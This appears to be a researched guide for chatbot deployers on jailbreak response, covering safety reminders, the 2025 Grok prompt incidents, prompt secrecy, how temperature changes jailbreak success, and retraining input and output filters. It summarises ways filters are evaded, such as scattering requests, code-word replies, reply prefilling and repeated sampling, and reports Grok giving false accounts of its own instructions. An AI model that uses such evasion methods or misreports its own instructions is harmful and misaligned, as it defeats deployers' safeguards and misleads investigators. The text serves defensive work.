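The choice of inputs explains much of the gap between 41% and 6.4%. Weng and colleagues kept only jailbreaks that had succeeded, so their starting figure had to be close to 100%. Mia and colleagues counted every attack, and about two thirds failed even without a reminder. If they had kept only the successful attacks, the reminder would have cut the success rate from 100% to about 19%, assuming it never made a failed attack succeed.

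That still leaves a gap between 19% and 41%. Llama-3.1-8B was one of the eight models Weng and colleagues studied, but the other seven may respond less well to reminders. The two teams also used different mixes of attacks and different models to judge the replies.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with the reminder's safety message. Weng and colleagues also tried a reminder that encouraged the model to be helpful, and it cut jailbreak success from 96% to 68%. This is probably because some jailbreaks depend on precise wording, so any added text can disrupt them. An attacker who knows about the added text can search for a jailbreak that works with it, so tests that reuse old jailbreaks will tend to overestimate how well a reminder works in a live product.

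The reminder's side effects also depend on the model. On Qwen3.5-4B, another small open model, Mia and colleagues found that the reminder raised refusals of safe questions only from 2.4% to 4.8%, and ratings for the quality and helpfulness of the model's answers improved. The safe questions came from a test that deliberately includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals than these figures suggest.

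The increase on Llama could still matter. Suppose that 1,000 of a chatbot's 10 million daily conversations are jailbreak attempts and that 1% of conversations contain a harmless question of this kind. At the rates for Llama-3.1-8B, the reminder would prevent about 276 successful jailbreaks a day and cause about 14,000 extra refusals, or 51 for each jailbreak prevented. A company might accept that many refusals to keep its chatbot from helping with biological weapons, but probably not to keep it from swearing.

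Adding a reminder only when it seems necessary can reduce this drawback. Weng and colleagues built a system that reads a model's internal signals before the model replies, then adds a safety reminder, a helpfulness reminder, both or neither. It cut jailbreak success to 35%. On harmless requests that the models had mostly refused, it cut refusals from 89% to 56%, while the ordinary self-reminder cut them only to 84%. Deployers usually can't use this method because they don't have access to the model's internal signals. Researchers have also used language models to write reminders, and RapidResponseBench, a test of quick responses to new jailbreaks, includes one such method.

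#### What small open models can show

Researchers use small open models because they are cheap to run, they don't change during an experiment and anyone can repeat the test. These models are good for studying how a reminder works and what kinds of side effects to expect, but much less useful for predicting the size of the effect in a commercial chatbot.

Commercial models are usually safer to begin with. In the robot study, their median rate of harmful responses was 23.7%, compared with 72.8% for open models, so there was less for a reminder to fix. Commercial models also started out better at following system prompts in general. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, GPT-5.4 kept to a plainly stated rule 98.4% of the time, so firmer wording could add at most 1.6 points.

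A commercial chatbot's long system prompt probably tells the model to avoid harm already, so adding another reminder is likely to achieve less than adding the first. Filters also stop many of the easier jailbreaks, which leaves the harder ones for the reminder to prevent. The GPT-4 result from 2023 is closer to a commercial product, but that model is long out of date.

Reminders protect agents even less. When Mia and colleagues attacked the planning stage of an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, 91% of its plans were unsafe without the reminder and 89% with it. Limiting the agent's tools is safer. A reminder is still worth testing on a text-only chatbot because the test takes an afternoon, but the team should use its own results to decide whether to keep it.

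### Grok in May 2025: an unauthorised change

A bad edit to the system prompt also reaches every new conversation within minutes. Early on 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into its replies on the social network X, including when users had asked about a baseball player's salary or the changing name of a streaming service. Elon Musk's AI company, then called xAI, blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder reported that the company restored the previous version.

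This was a behaviour failure, not a jailbreak, but it shows why prompt changes need a second approval. xAI already had a review process, but whoever made the change got around it. The company promised extra checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review. It also said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and set up a team to watch day and night for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

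*Grok's Fixation on South Africa* recounts an earlier incident in February, when an xAI engineer told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said the employee had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it. If one person could still change the prompt alone in May, xAI had not fixed the main weakness that incident had exposed. The software that releases a new prompt has to reject any change that lacks a second person's approval, because a written policy can't prevent someone from making a change alone.

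In both cases, users on X noticed the problem first. Some asked Grok for an explanation, which was not a reliable way to find the cause. When CNBC asked if it had instructions to promote the claims, Grok denied it, but in other replies it said its system prompt had told it to accept the claims as real. A model can generate a false account of its own instructions, so investigators need the recorded versions of the prompt.

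### Grok in July 2025: old instructions return

Less than two months later, Grok failed again after xAI updated some of the code that supplied its instructions. The update, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, restored old instructions that the company had stopped using. The next day, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The old instructions were live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), and xAI then paused Grok's replies.

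xAI looked for the cause by removing parts of the instructions and testing how Grok's behaviour changed, a method called ablation. It blamed a line that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

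The instruction about tone looks harmless when read alone and probably was in friendly threads, but following it in an abusive thread meant joining in the abuse. Users could exploit this by writing the kind of post they wanted Grok to imitate, and Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A team that tests a new prompt only on polite questions would miss this problem, so both the harmless and harmful test inputs should include hostile conversations.

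xAI removed the old instructions, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. Keeping a record of old versions is useful, but the live product should not be able to load one unless someone chooses to restore it. The team should also check which prompt the product is using after every release of code, even if nobody meant to change the prompt.

On 12 July, Musk wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both left-wing bias and "mechahitler". He said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025), meaning the underlying model and its training data. He added that the company's next foundation model should be much better.

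Musk's explanation seems to conflict with xAI's, which blamed the instructions, but both could be right. Removing the old lines may have ended the worst behaviour, while the model's training still made it hard to get the balance Musk wanted through instructions alone. His account is limited evidence, because he was also promoting the next model and his test was a few hours of edits by one person. Still, it fits the evidence from reminders, which did little for models whose training had left them unsafe. If several careful versions of a prompt fail in the same way, the team should stop editing it and change the model or the filters.

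### Whether to keep the prompt secret

Microsoft tried to keep Bing Chat's system prompt secret, but users got the chatbot to reveal it within days of its launch in February 2023. According to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, the prompt included an instruction not to disclose the chatbot's internal name, Sydney. The instruction failed because rules in a prompt only make unwanted responses less likely.

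Companies keep system prompts secret for security as well as to protect trade secrets. An attacker who knows the exact rules can look for gaps in them, or write a prompt injection in the same style that the model is more likely to follow. A new emergency rule may also reveal a weakness that the team has not finished fixing.

These reasons are weaker if attackers can get the prompt anyway. Neumann and colleagues found that researchers had extracted system prompts at consistently high rates across different methods and models, and that filters often failed to stop them. Secrecy then mainly keeps the prompt from people who follow the rules, such as customers and independent researchers. A team should assume that every prompt will leak, and leave out passwords, customer data and descriptions of working jailbreaks. It should use ordinary software to control who can see confidential files.

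Publishing the system prompt lets outsiders look for mistakes and see what a company has told its chatbot to do. Neumann and colleagues note that the US government accepts disclosure of the prompt as one way for companies to show that a model they sell to federal agencies is politically neutral. Outsiders also need to test the model, because they can't tell from the prompt how it behaves.

Companies still disagree about whether to publish their system prompts. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed Anthropic and xAI as publishing the prompts for their main chatbots, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not publish theirs. Anthropic had also committed to logging its changes, but its published prompts left out the descriptions of Claude's tools and did not cover businesses that use the model through Anthropic's API.

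xAI's case shows how a published prompt can differ from the one in use. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that the line about political correctness did not appear anywhere in the history of prompts that xAI had published. Someone at the company had to update the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested making the update automatic whenever a new prompt goes live. Without that, people who read xAI's published prompts in early July had no chance of spotting the instruction that xAI later blamed.

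For most chatbots, the case for publishing the system prompt is stronger than the case for keeping it secret. The company loses little reliable protection, and outsiders may catch errors that its reviewers missed. A reasonable exception is an emergency rule that would reveal a weakness the team hasn't fixed. The team can withhold that rule until a better fix is in place, then publish it with its dates and the reason for the delay.

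## Changing the temperature

A team can change the temperature as quickly as the system prompt. Lowering it prevents some jailbreaks but makes others more reliable. If the model refuses a request nine times and answers it the tenth, less randomness should make that answer less likely. Anthropic no longer lets customers change the temperature on its newest models.

### The formula

Before choosing each word, the model gives every word it knows a score. The sampling step then turns the scores into probabilities:

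pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here pᵢ is the probability of word i, zᵢ is its score, T is the temperature, and the sum covers all the words. At a temperature of 1, the formula uses the scores as they are. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles every gap between scores, so the leading word becomes more likely. Raising the temperature shrinks the gaps and gives unlikely words a better chance. The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of zero, so at that setting software simply picks the highest-scoring word every time.

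Suppose the model has only two ways to begin its reply, a refusal with a score of 2 and a forbidden answer with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the forbidden answer is 1 / (1 + exp(2)), or 0.119. At 0.5, it is 1 / (1 + exp(4)), or 0.018. In ten independent attempts, an attacker has a 0.72 chance of succeeding at least once at a temperature of 1 and a 0.17 chance at 0.5.

Suppose a jailbreak makes complying score 1 higher than refusing. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 then raises the probability of compliance from 0.73 to 0.88, because a lower temperature makes the higher-scoring option more likely.

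| Temperature | Refusing leads by 2: success on one attempt | Refusing leads by 2: at least one success in ten attempts | Complying leads by 1: success on one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.209 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

A lower temperature therefore suppresses rare slips and makes an effective jailbreak more reliable. With only two options, lowering the temperature makes a jailbreak succeed more often if its success rate is above one half and less often if it is below. Raising the temperature doesn't stop an effective jailbreak either. Going from 1 to 1.5 cuts its success rate only from 0.73 to 0.66 and makes the rare slip almost twice as common.

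### Where real text generation differs

A real model can begin a refusal or an answer in many ways, and temperature acts on each word separately. Suppose one opening leads to a forbidden answer and has a score of 1, while six others lead to refusals and each have a score of 0. The attacker gets an answer on 31% of attempts at a temperature of 1, 55% at 0.5, and 100% at zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring opening. A jailbreak that fails two thirds of the time could therefore succeed every time after the team lowers the temperature to zero. The one-half rule is only a first guess, so the team also has to run the jailbreak at the new temperature.

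A model makes hundreds of random choices in a reply, one for each token. The opening matters most because the model tends to continue as it began, but it can start to answer and then stop, or refuse and then help anyway. A higher temperature makes these changes more likely, but it also makes the text less coherent, so a reply without a refusal may still be useless to the attacker. Models that write out their reasoning first make many more random choices before they answer.

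Many products combine temperature with a cut-off. Top-p keeps only the most probable words, up to a chosen total probability, while top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable words. In the first example, a top-p of 0.85 would remove the forbidden answer at a temperature of 1, because the refusal alone has a probability of 0.881. A cut-off can remove a forbidden answer that is unlikely, but not one that a jailbreak has made the most likely reply.

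Replies still vary somewhat at a temperature of zero (see the first section). When Larsen ran each request five times at zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 18%. Most of these differences in wording did not change whether the model refused.

Finally, the example assumes that the attacker repeats the same message. Each rewording produces a new set of scores, and one version may give compliance the highest score. At a temperature of zero, rewording is the obvious way to keep trying.

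### Individual requests and averages

The clearest measurements of how temperature affects refusals come from Larsen's experiment, which collected 70,080 replies to plainly harmful requests. For each temperature, he counted the requests whose five replies did not all get the same label (refusal, partial answer or full compliance).

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean |
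|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 12.0% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 17.6% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 18.4% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

The mean rose from 7.8% at a temperature of 0 to 19.4% at 1, and more than half of the rise came between 0 and 0.3. A team that lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.7 can therefore expect little improvement in consistency. Many of the changes were less serious than a switch from refusal to full compliance. With all temperatures combined, 24.9% of requests changed label, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals.

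An older test seems to contradict these results. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) gave models 440 unsafe requests on 44 topics, normally at a temperature of 0.7, then repeated the test on six models at zero. The share of requests each model answered changed by between −3 and +5 percentage points, and by less than one point on average. The four models that mostly refused answered slightly more requests at zero, the opposite of what the two-way example would suggest, though one point is only four or five replies.

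Both results can be true because *SORRY-Bench* measured the average across all requests, while Larsen counted the individual requests whose outcome changed. For example, suppose a model receives 20 borderline requests. Refusing leads by 1 on ten of them, and complying leads by 1 on the other ten. At a temperature of zero, the model always refuses the first ten and always answers the second ten, so it complies half the time and no request changes outcome. At a temperature of 1, it still complies half the time on average, because the extra answers in the first group cancel out the extra refusals in the second. But over five attempts at each request, about 16 of the 20 will get both a refusal and an answer.

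Larsen's averages fit this explanation. Full compliance did not rise with temperature and was lowest at a temperature of 1, where the models fully complied with 3.0% of requests. He suggests that the more random replies may have been too incoherent to count as help.

Changing the temperature can matter to an attacker even when the average stays the same. In the imaginary case, someone who repeats each of the 20 requests five times gets answers to ten of them at a temperature of zero and about 18 at a temperature of 1.

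Lowering the temperature would probably not have helped with many of the requests that Larsen's models answered. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, the model complied fully at least once in 20 attempts. Larsen calculated that for the median one of these, an attacker would need two attempts on average, which means that the model complied about half the time. So in roughly half of these 454 combinations, full compliance was at least as common as all other outcomes combined, and a lower temperature could have made it more common.

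### What happens with jailbreaks

Experiments with jailbreaks also show no general benefit from a lower temperature. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested four kinds of automated attack on five open models. Raising the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 changed the attack success rate by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. The experiment used only ten harmful requests, so 18 points is equivalent to fewer than two requests.

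The temperature of the model that judged the replies made a much larger difference. Monteuuis and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge rated the reply harmful ten times in a row. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut the measured success rate of one attack from 86% to 32%. A team comparing two chatbot temperatures should therefore keep the judge's temperature at zero, or the judge's randomness may hide the effect.

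The effect of temperature also depends on the kind of attack. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that one attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% at a temperature of 0 to 20% at 1, while another showed no clear trend. The strong attacks in *Strong but Brittle* (2025) were about equally effective at every temperature from 0 to 1.6.

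The formula can explain both patterns. An attack that leaves refusal slightly ahead depends on chance, so it succeeds more often at a higher temperature. Temperature has little effect when an attack puts compliance far ahead. With a lead of 4, for example, the two-way model gives a success rate of 98% at a temperature of 1 and 92% at 1.6.

Repeating a request can reveal harmful replies that a single test would miss. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each harmful request 100 times without changing it. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. The attack success rate was 50% when a model judged the replies and 100% when a cruder check only looked for typical refusal phrases, so the measured rate depends heavily on how replies are judged. They concluded that safety training may make harmful replies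 unlikely without ruling them out.

A very small chance of success per attempt is enough to produce such a result. If an input works on 0.7% of attempts, an attacker who tries it 100 times has about a 50% chance of at least one success. In the two-way model, halving the temperature from 0.8 to 0.4 would reduce that chance to about 0.5%. Limiting the attacker to five attempts at the original temperature would reduce it to about 3%. The limit would leave ordinary users' replies unchanged, but an attacker with several accounts could get around it.

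### When a lower temperature is worth trying

A lower temperature is most likely to help when a jailbreak rarely works and attackers succeed by repeating it. The team can test this by running the exact input many times at the current temperature and at two or three lower ones, with the full system prompt and filters in place. If the success rate falls steadily as the temperature drops, lowering it may be useful while the team prepares a better fix. If the jailbreak already works most of the time, the team should try a different fix.

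Lowering the temperature makes a chatbot's output less varied, and how much this matters depends on the product. A chatbot that answers questions about parcel deliveries doesn't need much variety. One that helps people write stories will produce more predictable text, and users may get nearly the same draft each time they ask for another.

Lowering the temperature also makes over-refusals more consistent. Suppose the logit for refusing a harmless medical question is 1 higher than the logit for answering it. At a temperature of 1, a user who asks three times has a 61% chance of getting at least one answer. At 0.5 the chance is 32%, and at zero it is almost nil. The team should therefore include harmless borderline requests in the test, just as it would for a new system prompt.

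Apart from any effect on attacks, a low temperature makes a reported failure easier to reproduce, so engineers can investigate it faster. They can rerun the exchange at a low temperature on a private copy, without changing the public product. But a failure that appears only at the public temperature may not recur in that test, so they should also test at the original setting.

### Bing's Creative, Balanced and Precise modes

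Microsoft's changes to Bing Chat in early 2023 show that a team may achieve little by changing the temperature alone. While it was still limiting conversation length, Microsoft was also trying to make the chatbot more accurate without making it dull. Mikhail Parakhin, who led the work, wrote on Twitter that his team could make the chatbot very creative or keep it close to the facts, but that it was "super-hard to get both". When the team restricted invented claims, the chatbot often answered that it didn't know or merely repeated its search results.

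Someone suggested letting users choose the temperature. Parakhin replied, "Not the temperature, exactly, but yes, that's the control we are adding". The new setting let users choose between Creative, Balanced and Precise modes. By 1 March, about 90% of users had it, and Microsoft was keeping the other 10% as a control group. Parakhin preferred Creative, but said Precise was much more factual.

A user then asked what the switch did if it didn't set the temperature. Parakhin listed several changes, including different prompts and "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, and RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce replies that people rate highly. The modes differed in much more than randomness, and a user who switched from Creative to Precise may have been talking to a different model.

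Gwern Branwen, who had criticised the launch, thought Microsoft was relying on something like temperature for safety because it had skipped RLHF. He took Parakhin's later answer as a sign that the company had only recently added RLHF. This is possible, but Parakhin said only that the modes used differently trained models, and did not say how Microsoft had trained the earlier one.

Lowering the temperature would probably not have stopped Bing Chat from arguing with users in long conversations. More argument was already the most likely continuation, so lowering it could have made the chatbot argue more consistently. Shorter conversations and better training addressed the cause more directly.

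The three modes also made testing harder, because each combination of model and prompt could have its own weaknesses. A jailbreak that failed in Precise might still work in Creative. A team that offers several modes has to test a fix in all of them and record which one the user chose in its logs.

### Which models still have the setting

Anthropic has gradually reduced its customers' control over sampling. In 2025, developers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still set either the temperature or top-p, though Anthropic told them not to set both. Anthropic's Ruby library reference lists top-p and top-k as unsupported on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. The next Opus model, 4.7, came out on 16 April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8, return an error if a request sets any temperature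 other than the default, according to Anthropic's release notes.

The same is broadly true of the newest models. The Amazon Web Services documentation page *Claude Fable 5* says the temperature must be 1.0 or left unset. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k.

OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, lists temperature as "ignored" on Claude Sonnet 5 in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A deployer could lower the setting during an incident, see no error and wrongly believe that the chatbot had become more predictable. An error would at least have shown that the change had failed. A simple check is to send the same harmless, open-ended request 20 times before the change and 20 times after it.

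Other developers have restricted the setting too. *SORRY-Bench*, which tested OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, reports that OpenAI fixed their temperature at 1.0 in 2024. TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a guide for a library that connects software to several companies' models, gives an example that sets a temperature of 0.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But TanStack warns in *sampling options to model options* that some reasoning models ignore the temperature. A deployer therefore has to check the exact model and version, and check again after every upgrade. Companies that run open models on their own computers can still set any temperature.

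Losing the temperature setting does little harm to safety, because its effects are so inconsistent, and it stops attackers with developer access from raising the temperature to make unsafe replies more common. Fable 5.2 also blocks a more dangerous option, which let developers write the first words of the model's reply. When *SORRY-Bench* started replies in a cooperative way, five open models answered between 19 and 58 percentage points more of the unsafe requests. Deployers whose model still has this option should keep it out of users' reach.

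On Fable 5.2, a deployer can still change the system prompt, the fallback model and the "effort" level. Effort controls how much the model reasons before it replies, not how random each choice is, so it doesn't replace temperature. It has five levels and defaults to high. On the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 it defaults to medium, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, and customers can't switch reasoning off on either model. A deployer would have to test whether a different level makes a particular jailbreak work less often.

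Falling back to another model is more directly useful. When Anthropic's filters decline a request to Fable 5.2, the deployer's software receives the category of the refusal and can send the request to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. The deployer can instead show the user the refusal, which is safer if the fallback model might answer a forbidden request that the filters caught.

On Fable 5.2, a request returns an error by default if the deployer's software edits the system prompt mid-conversation and then sends back the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic advises developers to add the new instruction as a separate system message later in the conversation, on platforms that allow it. Deployers should test this before an incident, or their first attempt to tighten a rule may break every open conversation.

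## Retraining the filters around the model

If a jailbreak keeps working after the team changes the system prompt, the remaining repairs involve training. Teams usually retrain a filter before the main model, because a filter is far smaller and has only one job. The Chinese security company Sangfor can train a new version of its filter in about six hours on eight graphics chips, as Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. A new filter changes only which messages the product blocks, so the team doesn't have to retest everything the main model can do. The team can also restore the old filter if something goes wrong.

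Extra training of the main model may also achieve less than filters do. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters that Anthropic built around Claude. In early experiments, the researchers trained a model on attacks that had succeeded, but what it learned did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to code. They also replayed a sample of attacks from a jailbreaking contest. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against the normal model. An input filter cut this to 2%, and adding an output filter cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because the attackers had reworded many questions so heavily that the answers no longer helped. Those filters were a strict prototype that blocked far too much. A later version did better on the same attacks while refusing about 1.7% of ordinary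 traffic, although the contestants never got to attack it.

### What input and output filters can see

An input filter can stop a request before the model writes anything, but it delays every user's reply if the product waits for its decision. An output filter can wait for the whole reply, which is slow, or score the reply as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does. After each token (a word or word fragment), Anthropic's filter estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the product cuts the reply off when the score gets too high.

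The product can't take back what the user has already read, so the filter has to react early. In 117 of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts that Sharma and colleagues checked, the filter stopped the reply only after harmful information had come out. During the contest, a separate bug in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had triggered. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the bug. A team should therefore test the complete product as well as the filter.

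Inputs are usually much longer than replies. In a sample of Claude's traffic, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average reply about 600, so an input filter had to process about 32 times as much text as an output filter.

Filters that check only the prompt or only the reply also miss some attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past Anthropic's input filter by scattering a request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text. They could get past the output filter by having the model reply in code words that made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. Anthropic's newer filters, which it calls exchange classifiers, therefore evaluate each reply together with the prompt.

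| | Input filter | Output filter | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The user's message and earlier turns | The reply | Both |
| Delay | May hold up the first word | Little, if it scores the reply as it appears | Similar to an input filter, then little |
| Cost | Grows with the length of the input | Grows with the length of the reply | 50% more than separate filters in Anthropic's first version |
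| What it tends to miss | Requests in pieces that the model puts together | Replies in code words | Requests spread over separate conversations |

### Rapid response, step by step

A team that has found a new jailbreak may have only a handful of real examples, too few to train a filter well. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed using a language model to generate more. They doubted that anyone would soon build a perfect defence, and argued that developers should learn to block a whole family of attacks shortly after seeing one of them.

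Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a public jailbreak gets the chatbot to write convincing scam messages. The team could respond as follows:

1. It collects a few exchanges in which the jailbreak worked. Peng and colleagues tested the method with as few as one example of each kind of attack, while Sangfor asks for at least 30 and a written description of the technique.
2. A language model summarises the technique, then writes variants that use it to request other forbidden things. Peng and colleagues tried to generate 1,000 variants for each kind of attack. If every example were about scams, the filter might learn to recognise the subject and miss the technique.
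3. The team removes bad variants. Some don't preserve the technique, and others no longer ask for anything harmful. Sharma and colleagues recommend checking that generated attacks actually work on a model without safety training, because poor examples can make a filter worse.
4. It adds about as many harmless requests. Some should look like the jailbreak and some should share its subject, such as a bank employee asking how customers can recognise a scam.
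5. It retrains the filter on the mixture.
6. It sets the blocking threshold, the score above which the filter blocks a message.
7. It runs the new filter on live traffic without letting it block anything, checks what it would have blocked, and then releases it.

To set the threshold, the team first decides how many false positives it can accept. If the limit is one in 1,000, the team can score 100,000 harmless messages that were not in the training data and choose the threshold that blocks the 100 with the highest scores. It then checks how many unseen variants of the jailbreak this threshold catches. If it catches too few, the team can improve the training data or accept more false positives.

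Peng and colleagues set their filter's threshold so that the refusal rate on the training data stayed the same as before. This is convenient but risky, because the filter was trained to classify the harmless messages in that data as harmless. It will probably raise more false alarms on new messages.

### RapidResponseBench

To compare ways of adapting, Peng and colleagues built a test called RapidResponseBench. It uses six kinds of attack:

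- a second model that keeps rewriting a prompt until it works
- requests hidden inside another task, such as completing a document
- instructions to add a warning instead of refusing
- very long prompts filled with examples of a model complying
- gradual escalation over several turns
- requests in code

Each kind also has an altered version that the defence is not given in advance, to imitate an attacker who changes a method after it stops working. The target models were GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind the same input filter.

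After retraining on one example of each kind of attack, the filter cut the average success rate more than 240-fold on the same kinds of attack and more than 15-fold on altered ones. It also caused the smallest rise in refusals of harmless requests. That last result looks somewhat better than it should, because the harmless requests in the training data and the test came from the same collection of chatbot conversations.

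| Method | How it uses the examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained filter | Trains the filter on the examples and variants | Best on both the same and the altered attacks |
| Pattern matching | A language model writes text patterns that match the examples | More than 15-fold reduction on the same attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Embeddings | A simple classifier compares numerical summaries of each prompt's meaning | Also lost much of its effect on altered attacks |
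| Examples in the filter's prompt | The filter sees the five known attacks most similar to the new message | Lost less on altered attacks than patterns or embeddings |
| Added defence prompt | A language model writes a safety reminder to follow the user's message | Sometimes did better on altered attacks than on the original ones |

When the researchers trained the filter only on repeated copies of the real examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over the original and altered versions. Training with variants from 1,000 generation attempts for each kind of attack cut this to about 1.3%. Pattern matching and embeddings improved too, but the attack success rate against them only halved. The variants hardly helped the defence prompt. Without them, it had beaten both the retrained filter and pattern matching, so it is a reasonable choice for the first hour, before the variants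 are ready.

Generating more variants helped more than using a better model to write them. Switching from the weakest model tested to the strongest cut successful attacks on the retrained filter by about 40%, but some stronger models did worse than weaker ones. A team can therefore start with whatever suitable model it has.

#### What the test assumes

Peng and colleagues assumed the developer can find successful jailbreaks after the replies have gone out. Their test starts each defence with a confirmed example, so it leaves out the time a real team spends looking for one. If nobody notices a jailbreak for three months, a filter that takes a day to retrain still leaves users exposed for three months and a day. Detectors also go out of date, and the attacks they miss are the ones the team most needs as examples.

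The models in the test are now old, and by July 2026 OpenAI's flagship was GPT-5.6 Sol. Mia and colleagues point out that modern models resist plain harmful requests much better than the models on which researchers first studied many attacks and defences. A 240-fold improvement is therefore unlikely today. A defence should now be judged by the protection it adds to the model's own refusals, which varies greatly between models and attacks.

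Newer attack programs discover and combine strategies by themselves, and some defences now train against such programs without waiting for an incident. *DARWIN* (2026) pairs a filter with an attacker that keeps developing new methods. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine tests. The system in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for new jailbreak research at a chosen interval, such as weekly or monthly, and adds a summary of each technique to the reference material its filter uses.

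### Retraining in a live product

The best evidence that rapid response works outside the laboratory comes from the company Sangfor. Since April 2026, it has used a largely automatic version of the process above to update its filter, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without extra help. The threats included new jailbreak techniques and subjects the filter had never learned to block, such as help with gambling.

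Each update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand. People spent about two hours of each update confirming the threat and preparing examples. Generating about 4,000 training examples took five hours, checking them took three and training took six. Two of the six updates that Ming and colleagues studied in detail needed another eight hours of corrective training.

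The harmless examples were as important in retraining as the attacks. Before one update, the filter treated almost any role-play as an attack and blocked 67% of the harmless messages in that test. Sangfor rewrote ordinary safe requests in the same style to teach the filter not to block messages for their style alone. False positives fell to 1.7%, while the filter still caught 98% of the attacks. For gambling, by contrast, the filter originally caught only 43% of harmful requests, and an update raised this to 99%.

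Sangfor also uses the current filter to choose the training data. The system keeps every new example that the filter gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and a sample of the easy ones. Dropping the easy examples made the results clearly worse, probably because the filter lost some of what it had learned. For the same reason, each update starts from the original base model and trains on the examples kept from all previous rounds. The team can therefore discard a bad update without it affecting later ones.

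A new version of the filter goes live only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and drops by no more than five points on any earlier threat. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a filter misses attacks or blocks harmless messages. After six updates, the filter scored at least 96 on all six threats in the study, up from between 22 and 84 at the start.

But training on old attacks did little to prepare the filter for new ones. Its score on a technique that disguises requests as mathematical symbols rose only from 58 to 69 over five updates. The sixth update, which included examples of that technique, raised the score to 97. Retraining closes known gaps quickly, but the first users of a new technique will often get through.

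The system failed on attacks in less common languages because the models that write its training data are weak in those languages. It also handles only single exchanges, so it cannot counter attacks that escalate gradually over a conversation. Sangfor still requires a person to confirm each threat before training begins. This takes some time but makes it harder for attackers to corrupt the filter by feeding it misleading examples.

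### Training a filter from written rules

Anthropic can start building its Constitutional Classifiers without an example of a jailbreak. Staff write a list of rules, called a constitution, that describes what the filters should allow and block. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then writes requests and replies for every category on the list. Other programs translate and reword them, or put them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the filters on the results, together with harmless material from contractors.

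Staff can cover a new danger by adding a rule and generating new training data. Rules about permitted subjects are just as useful, because they give the filter examples of harmless requests that are close to prohibited ones. Sharma and colleagues found that a fuller list of harmless categories reduced false positives.

#### The first generation

Anthropic first tested a prototype in a two-month contest with prizes of up to $15,000. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, though the total could have been anywhere from about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

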